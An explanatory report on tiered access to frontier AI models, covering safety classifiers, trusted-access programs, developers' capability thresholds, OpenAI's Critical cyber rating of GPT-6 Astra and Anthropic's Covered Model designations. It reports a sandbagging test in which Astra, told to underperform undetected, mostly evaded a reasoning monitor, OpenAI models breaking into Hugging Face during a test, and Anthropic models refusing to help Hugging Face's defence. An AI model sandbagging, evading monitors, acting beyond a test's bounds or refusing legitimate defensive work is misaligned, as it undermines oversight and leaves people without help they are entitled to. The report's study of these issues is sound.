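# Tiered access to frontier AI models: who decides which models are restricted, and what happens when older versions are retired

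## What does it mean to sell access to an AI model in tiers?

Tiered access means offering AI models to different customers on different conditions. The developer is the company that trains a model and sets its terms; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It opens some models to anyone who pays, attaches extra conditions to others, and reserves a few for users it has vetted. An access tier is a set of models, safeguards and conditions open to one class of customer.

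Tiers are possible because customers of the strongest commercial models rent the use of a model and never receive a copy. A model is at bottom a very large file of numbers, its weights, which training has produced. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, keeps that file on its own servers; the customer sends a request and gets an answer back. Whoever controls the servers can decide who gets an answer, to which questions, and until when. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Tiers have little hold on people who run the file themselves.)

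### How customers reach a model

Most people use a model through an app. Companies that build a model into their own products use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and usually pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Customers can also go through a cloud partner such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which resells access to a developer's models alongside its other computing services. Anthropic offers all three routes to its strongest generally available model for technical work, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

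Customers using the same Claude model may have their data processed by different companies, depending on which service they buy it through. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data on its own API and on Microsoft's platform. Amazon and Google each offer two Claude services, one where Anthropic processes the data and one where the cloud partner does.

A customer's software has to specify a model by name, and that name can either refer to a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version, which stays the same for as long as it is available. An alias is a name that the model's developer can point at a newer snapshot at any time. On 24 November 2026, for example, OpenAI moved the alias "chat-latest" to the newest model in its ChatGPT app, according to its *Changelog*. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that names without a date, such as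 "claude-sonnet-4-6", look like aliases but have been snapshots since that generation of models.

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests to a model, or its answers, and can block or redirect them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its new classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). A flagged request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is known as fallback, and the user was told. Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes the many people who never ask about viruses or software exploits. At launch most biology and chemistry requests fell back, so a working biologist would have seen it far more often.

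Anthropic keeps the weights of a named snapshot fixed but may change the systems around them, including these classifiers. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against helping rival developers build frontier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticized this safeguard for lowering the model's performance without telling users. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model without changing the name "claude-fable-5".

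The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its own capability and safety tests, records that change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this launch runs to more than 300 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons and hacking to the model's tendency to mislead users. The Simula researchers compared it with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test systems, very large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. They found similar practices across the industry. A customer who wants to know why a model was placed in a restricted tier must therefore rely mostly on the developer's own measurements.

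The last basic term is zero data retention (ZDR), which means that the developer does not store prompts and answers once it has processed the request. Developers otherwise commonly keep some record of traffic to catch abuse. OpenAI, for instance, by default keeps logs that may contain prompts and answers for up to 30 days. ZDR appeals to organizations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it hard to leave data with a supplier. Anthropic's customers have to ask for ZDR, and even then the company may keep data where the law requires it and may hold flagged conversations for up to two years.

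### Who, which safeguards, what terms

Access tiers differ in who may use the model, which safeguards are active, or what terms the customer has to accept. A developer can change any one of these without changing the others. Price is the most visible difference between models, but it has little to do with access tiers. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed models ranging from Claude Haiku 5.5, starting at $0.10 per million input tokens, to Claude Fable 5.1 at $10, and any customer could choose any of them.

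In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched one new model under two names, at the same price. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 was limited to a small group of organizations that defend important software, for whom Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity safeguards. The system card describes them as "two configurations" of a single model, with the same weights.

| | Who could use it in June 2026 | Safeguards | Data terms | Price per million tokens, in / out |
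|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (the older model) | Anyone | Narrower set of classifiers | Zero data retention possible | $5 / $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | New classifiers, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 30-day retention | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | Cybersecurity classifiers lifted | 30-day retention | $10 / $50 |

How much a customer loses by being in the open tier depends on their work. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 when its classifiers didn't flag the request. On hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 answered instead, so Fable 5 performed like Opus 4.8. An accountant therefore lost almost nothing by using Fable 5. For a security team without approval, Fable 5 was twice the price of Opus 4.8 and no better at the work the team cared about most.

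However, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for both configurations, whoever the customer was and whichever cloud it bought from. The requirement was tied to the model's capability, and having the safeguards on did not remove it. A customer could be fully entitled to use Fable 5 and still find that its data terms conflicted with a promise to the customer's own clients.

At the launch Anthropic also announced a program for biologists, who would get the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off and its cybersecurity safeguards still on. In October it reorganized access for security professionals into three tiers, which covered Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as the Mythos line. Anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the same publicly available model now behaves differently depending on the user's level of access.

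OpenAI also has tiers, called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models for defensive work such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and gives access to models trained for penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weak points), such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's most restricted tier therefore offers a different model, while Anthropic's offers the same model with fewer classifiers. The industry calls both arrangements trusted access, a program that gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

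### Where the practice came from

The idea of holding back a language model for safety reasons goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the smallest version in February, the next in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), in November. The company worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and wanted time to study each size before releasing the next. It also created a small early form of vetted access by letting four research institutions use the model early to study misuse, bias and detection, some of them under a legal agreement that barred commercial use.

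OpenAI watched online forums for signs of abuse and found discussion of it but little actual abuse. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that this evidence was limited because they could not observe states or skilled criminal groups. They also saw that holding back the largest model would work only briefly. Students had already built their own versions of GPT-2, and a determined imitator could have done the same using the smaller models and their published description.

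Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, extended this criticism, arguing that staged release was only "selective disclosure". The developer chooses which files to publish, but then cannot control how people use them, take them back, or stop recipients from passing them on. He also argued that no amount of disclosure would enable the good uses while preventing the bad ones. He proposed instead that developers keep the model and let people use it through an interface. This "structured access" needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building a copy.

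Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case, and it could monitor use and cut off anyone who broke the rules. He also mentioned that a developer could add tiered access for different types of user. The chapter's examples are long out of date, but the present system is recognizably the one it describes.

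Shevlane recognized the objection that this arrangement gives a great deal of power to the developer, which also has something to sell. He gave two answers. First, publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives nobody a say over how others use it, so open release does not spread that kind of power either. Second, decisions about access need not stay with the developer, because governments or independent bodies could set the standards. The first answer seems right, though limited. The second is a proposal, and it helps customers only where someone has put it into practice.

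For several years after GPT-3, the leading developers mostly sold their best models to anyone who wanted them. Anthropic departed sharply from this practice on 7 April 2026 with *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had better safeguards.

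On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations, and a week later the company released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that Anthropic had gone in less than three months from considering a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards to releasing one that anybody could use. Anthropic said its safeguards had improved. Dianne Penn, a head of product there, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place", but admitted that they would block some harmless requests at first. This fits what Anthropic had said in April. It also means that Anthropic moved the line between restricted and public models in nine weeks, based on its judgement of its own classifiers.

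### The developer's two powers

The developer decides whether a new model goes to everyone on ordinary terms, to everyone on special terms, or only to people it has approved. Anthropic applies special terms to models it considers in need of extra safeguards, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* has the current list.

A company also retires its old models. It first deprecates a model, which means announcing that the model will be retired. The model still works until its retirement date (OpenAI says "shutdown"), after which requests to it fail. OpenAI's published schedule lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3, two of its leading models of 2025. Companies usually retire models for practical reasons. Anthropic said in the spring 2026 version of its *Model deprecations* that it does so to free capacity for new models, and acknowledged that this forces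 people who value a particular model to switch.

Customers are exposed to both powers because they have no copy of the model. This lets a developer withdraw a dangerous capability, which Shevlane counted as a great advantage of structured access, but it also lets a developer withdraw a model that a hospital or bank has spent a year testing. Either power would be easier to live with alone. If old models ran forever, a customer who disliked the terms on a new one could keep using the old one. If every new model came on the old terms, retirement would mean little more than the work of switching. But a company that uses Opus 4.8 because it needs zero data retention can turn down Fable 5 only while Opus 4.8 is still running. After that, it has to choose among the newer models that Anthropic has left out of the Covered category. Opus 5.5 is currently one of them, and Anthropic will decide whether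 its successor is too.

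## How do developers decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually a dangerous one, at which a developer says a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that the company writes itself and can revise. The frameworks resemble one another, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus on cyber thresholds among the Forum's member firms. Each framework describes in a sentence or two what a dangerous model could do, rather than just setting a cutoff score on a test, and people at the company decide whether the evidence fits that description.

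### The written thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can run the whole production process through connected equipment without human help.

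In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (a hardened system has extra defences against intrusion). A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The industry calls an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about a zero-day exploit.
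- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and must secure the model while developing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI will halt development of such a model until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

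A developer can still sell a model that reaches either level. OpenAI lists several ways to argue that a dangerous model is safe to release, including "trust-based access", which means giving access only to people who will not misuse it. Crossing a threshold can therefore lead to an access tier, or to stronger refusals or closer monitoring for everyone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, has four thresholds, none of them for cybersecurity. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use existing kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise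 need to create a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The other two thresholds cover models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage high-stakes work, and models that can automate AI research.

At CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain the protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers, exemptions from them for trusted users, a continual search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) and measures against theft of the weights. At CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses, and it will advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

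According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. But in February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

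Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels to identify significant but lesser risks earlier. These cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not yet cyberattacks.

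Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, Google examines the model more closely and prepares a response plan. If it finds that a model has reached a critical level for misuse, it must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company, and support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. It must also protect the weights to a recommended standard or decide that its existing security is adequate. Unlike OpenAI's Critical level, Google's misuse levels don't require these release safeguards for internal use or further development.

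Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies this procedure to Gemini 4, one kind of danger at a time. For weapons, Google describes its threat model and assesses Gemini 4 against the Critical and then the Tracked levels. It then discusses independent tests and considers whether the model may have recognized that it was being tested and deliberately done badly. Google assesses cybersecurity separately. The report also covers a trusted access program called Fairwind.

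According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in AI companies' published documents, Google reported that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. Google can also respond to an alert by moving the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

In all three frameworks, what happens after a model crosses a threshold depends partly on competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available, since its own release would then add little risk. Equally capable models could therefore reach customers on different terms, depending on whether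 competitors had already released similar ones.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

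Under the framework, OpenAI should start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI put Astra in isolated test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and began monitoring all of its agentic work, in which it acts through tools. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

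The threshold does not explain all of the delay to Astra's release. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. OpenAI then paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. A spokesperson told Forlini that this pause and the extra safety work afterwards delayed the release by some weeks.

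OpenAI's automated evidence began with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the fix the makers later issued, and must build a working attack. It has five attempts and earns partial credit for reaching intermediate stages. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest setting for how long it reasons before answering.

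However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high because of contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes material from the test. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled. The Critical threshold is about new flaws, and working out an attack on one of those shows more capability than remembering a published flaw, though an attacker might not care which flaw worked.

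OpenAI therefore built a replacement set from 20 serious flaws in the same component, all made public after the end of Astra's training data. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began telling the software's maintainers about them. These results largely address the worry that Astra was remembering flaws from its training data. Still, 20 flaws in a single component is a narrow sample, and the model again started from flaws that people had already found.

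The expert assessments matched the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a hardened target and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. The specialists could step in for safety and to check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack on one target, a browser, after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the other target, an operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

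On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Her description closely matches the condition about zero-day exploits, so that is presumably the one OpenAI thought Astra had met.

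Whether two targets count as "many hardened real-world critical systems" is debatable. In tests for OpenAI by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the challenges it solved involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the hardest group.

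In the browser test, people noticed the missing protections and told Astra to try again. This could raise doubt about whether it worked "without human intervention", but I would not put much weight on that, because they gave it no help with the attack itself.

 

A stricter reading of the results could have left Astra at High, and OpenAI chose the more cautious label.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, two days after the designation. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through its Daybreak program. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and had promised a halt until it specified a Critical standard. OpenAI did pause some work on Astra and described its new controls at length, but it did not announce a revised framework or a general standard for Critical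 models in its August or September post. Instead, it judged that Astra's own safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

### Acting before the evidence is in

OpenAI had classified an earlier model on much weaker evidence. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In this kind of precautionary classification, the developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it can't rule out that the model has crossed that threshold.

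OpenAI had signalled this approach two months before. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI wrote that it expected the trend to continue and would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. It had done something similar in biology, issuing a warning in June 2025 and rating its ChatGPT Agent High in July.

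On 7 August, OpenAI began applying stricter controls to Astra as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it concluded that the model had. OpenAI applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without such a finding.

The main argument for precaution is that tests tend to understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. A developer that waits for proof of a dangerous capability may first see it when an attacker uses it. Wrongly clearing a model can also hurt people who never used it, while wrongly restricting one mostly inconveniences customers.

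That inconvenience can be serious, though. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the July attack, but the models refused to help, and the company had to turn to an open Chinese model. A precautionary label is also hard for a customer to dispute, because a developer that says it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold needs only to point to gaps in its knowledge, not to results showing that the model has crossed it.

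### A restriction that no threshold required

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The company's scaling policy did not require the restriction, since it had no cyber threshold at the time, and later revisions have not added one.

*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's framework, records the company's assessment that Mythos Preview had likely crossed a different threshold, CB-1. That threshold calls for classifiers and security measures. A developer can sell a model to everyone with these in place, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, so CB-1 does not explain why Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

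On 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised the policy to make clear that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if no rule required a pause. It described the change as clarifying a freedom it already had (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave vetted defenders access to more of a model's hacking ability than the public got, but only OpenAI had a published cyber threshold. A customer who read Anthropic's policy in March would have found no sign that the company might restrict access to a model because of its hacking ability. The Covered Model category, which carries Anthropic's data retention terms, also depends on the company's own judgement of a model's capabilities.

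### Where judgement enters

Developers acknowledge that their assessments are partly subjective. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google expects "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

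One difficulty is that benchmarks become saturated, meaning that models score so well on them that the benchmarks can no longer tell the models apart. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the hacking puzzles and another test it had used to identify High models, because both were saturated. Each replacement needs a new indicative threshold, the score at which OpenAI suspects that a model has crossed the real one. For Critical biology, OpenAI used four tests on Astra, three of them new. It set provisional indicative thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that this was difficult. Astra scored below the indicative thresholds on all four tests, but this is reassuring only if those thresholds are roughly right.

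Tests can also have plain defects. In one older biology test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because the name of a setting in the test software revealed this. OpenAI retired that test as well.

Safeguards complicate the measurements further. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on a test made of dangerous questions, even if it knows the answers. OpenAI deals with this in some tests by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability. These are Astra's results on the four tests for High capability in biology:

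| What the test covers | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

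Astra passed two of the four thresholds on raw scores. Counting refusals as correct raised its score on the hands-on knowledge test from well below the threshold to well above it, which brought the total to three. The true score on that test could be anywhere between 63% and 90%. OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols are saturated. It treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion.

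For other tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, or loosens the safeguards. The published cyber results for Astra, for example, reflect what approved Daybreak users can do with the model rather than what the ordinary version will do. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what an attacker could get the model to do by defeating the safeguards. But it means the Critical label describes a more capable system than the one most customers use.

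A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

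Developers also have to interpret the wording of their thresholds. In December 2025 OpenAI said that models with High cyber capability include those that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop such exploits of all severity levels in *many* well-defended systems without human intervention. No benchmark measures "many", so the boundary between the two levels depends heavily on how OpenAI's staff read that word.

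Developers also change the wording of their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold, which had described a model that helps moderately resourced teams that have expert support. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists through the whole process of making a new weapon. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called this a clarification and not a change of substance. On its face, though, the new bar is higher, because a model could help a team that already has experts without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

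Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times and says that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". One criterion in the current version is whether AI is progressing at twice the rate one would expect without significant help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not count as crossing the threshold if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed level.

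## Which new models count as "similar or higher" in capability?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that its new data retention terms would also apply to "future models with similar or higher capability levels". Customers who depended on zero data retention needed to know which later models Anthropic would count as similar. Anthropic has since released several models that match or beat Fable 5 on many published tests. It has put only some of them in its Covered Model category, which carries the retention terms.

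### The published wordings

The launch post uses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the baseline, so anyone with good enough test results could work out whether a later model is at least similar in capability. But in the next sentence, Anthropic applied the 30-day rule to "Mythos-class models", a family that began with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic decides which models belong to that family.

A help article on the same change, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, applies the terms to Mythos-class models and to "future models with similar capabilities that we designate as covered models". This adds a condition, because a model with similar capabilities stays on the customer's existing terms until Anthropic designates it. Anthropic has since retitled the article *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and kept the condition. Further down, though, Anthropic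 says it wants to look for misuse of this class and of future models that are "similarly or more capable", which is the same comparison the launch post makes.

On the help page that lists the Covered Models, Anthropic no longer uses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a baseline. It says it "may" designate models when they "cross capability thresholds that warrant additional safeguards or other treatment". It doesn't name the thresholds, and "other treatment" is vague. Lower on the page, it defines a Covered Model as one whose capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create a higher risk if someone misuses them. It then repeats the first test without the word "thresholds".

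Suppose Anthropic releases a model as capable as Fable 5. The retention terms apply to it under the launch post, but under the help article they apply only if Anthropic chooses to designate the model. The model arguably falls outside the definition on the help page because it is not a step up from earlier models, but Anthropic could still designate it on the ground that it needs extra safeguards.

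The unnamed thresholds are probably not those of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because those don't separate Mythos 5.1, which is a Covered Model, from Opus 5.5, which was released three weeks later and is not. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the lower of its two weapons thresholds, but not CB-2, and it treated Opus 5.5 the same way. It also found both models well short of replacing its own researchers. The policy has no cyber threshold that could separate them.

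### The list and its gaps

Anthropic has designated models on three dates:

| Designation date | Available to everyone | Available to approved partners |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Each row again lists a single model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains this for the second pair. The six names on the list therefore represent only three decisions by Anthropic.

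The help page gives no metric, such as a score or a named set of tests, that would let a customer predict the next decision. It also gives no way for customers to request a review of a decision, and no schedule for Anthropic to remove a model from the list as newer ones surpass it.

Anthropic also doesn't promise any warning before it designates a model. The June and November designations took effect on the day the models came out, and the August one came a day before the date on the models' system card. Customers therefore learned a model's terms at about the time they could first use it, which did them little harm because nobody had yet built anything on it. But the page doesn't limit designation to new models, and the terms apply as soon as Anthropic adds a model's name. For retirements, by contrast, Anthropic promises to always email affected customers.

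Anthropic's later publications do little to fill these gaps. Anthropic updated the help page in November to add the 5.2 models but did not add a test. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), which announced a way to soften the retention rule in September, again uses the term "Mythos-class models". *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) reports that this option reached public beta in November. The option softens the retention rule for customers but does not change which models Anthropic designates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses the term "covered models", but there it means the models that the report's argument about misalignment deals with.

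### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, about six weeks after Fable 5 and at half the price. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on eight of the 13 benchmarks Anthropic used to compare them. The system card uses a slightly different set of benchmarks. By a count of its summary table, Opus 5 leads on nine of the 14 rows that allow a comparison, one of which uses a score from Mythos 5 in place of Fable 5.

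Opus 5 trails in five rows, four of them by less than a percentage point. The exception is a test of professional medical questions, where it scored 59.8 against 66.0 for Mythos 5. Its leads are mostly wider. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete business tasks from start to finish, it scored 26.0% against 17.4% for Fable 5. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 70.6% against 66.1%.

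Opus 5's largest lead over Fable 5 was on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard technical tasks, where it scored 43.3% to Fable 5's 33.8%. The gap is partly an effect of safeguards. When Anthropic ran the test itself, with similar results, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of its requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, compared with 5% for Opus 5. Fable 5's score therefore partly reflects the performance of an older model. The comparison is fair for customers choosing between the two products, since they get the fallback too, but it is a poor guide to designation, which depends on what the underlying model can do. The same problem affects an independent index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which put Opus 5 at 61 points and Fable 5 "with fallback" at 60, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

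Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, avoids most of this because it includes a score for Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3), and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic noted that the Opus 5 score was nominally the highest it had ever measured, but statistically indistinguishable from the Mythos 5 score.

In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 "is not more capable overall" than Fable 5. The index supports that conclusion, but the launch post's test covered models of similar *or* higher capability, and two statistically indistinguishable models are surely similar.

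Anthropic had a better argument about dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that the model does not advance the frontier in risky dual-use capabilities, and that it trails Mythos 5 in both biology research and offensive cybersecurity. The system card has these results for hacking, with safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
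| Complete exploits of known flaws in Chrome's code engine (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on an old version of Firefox | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source targets where the model found any flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

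Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was clearly worse at turning them into attacks. Still, on three of the five measures it was closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. SiliconANGLE reported that Opus 5 scored zero on exploitation, which does not match these results.

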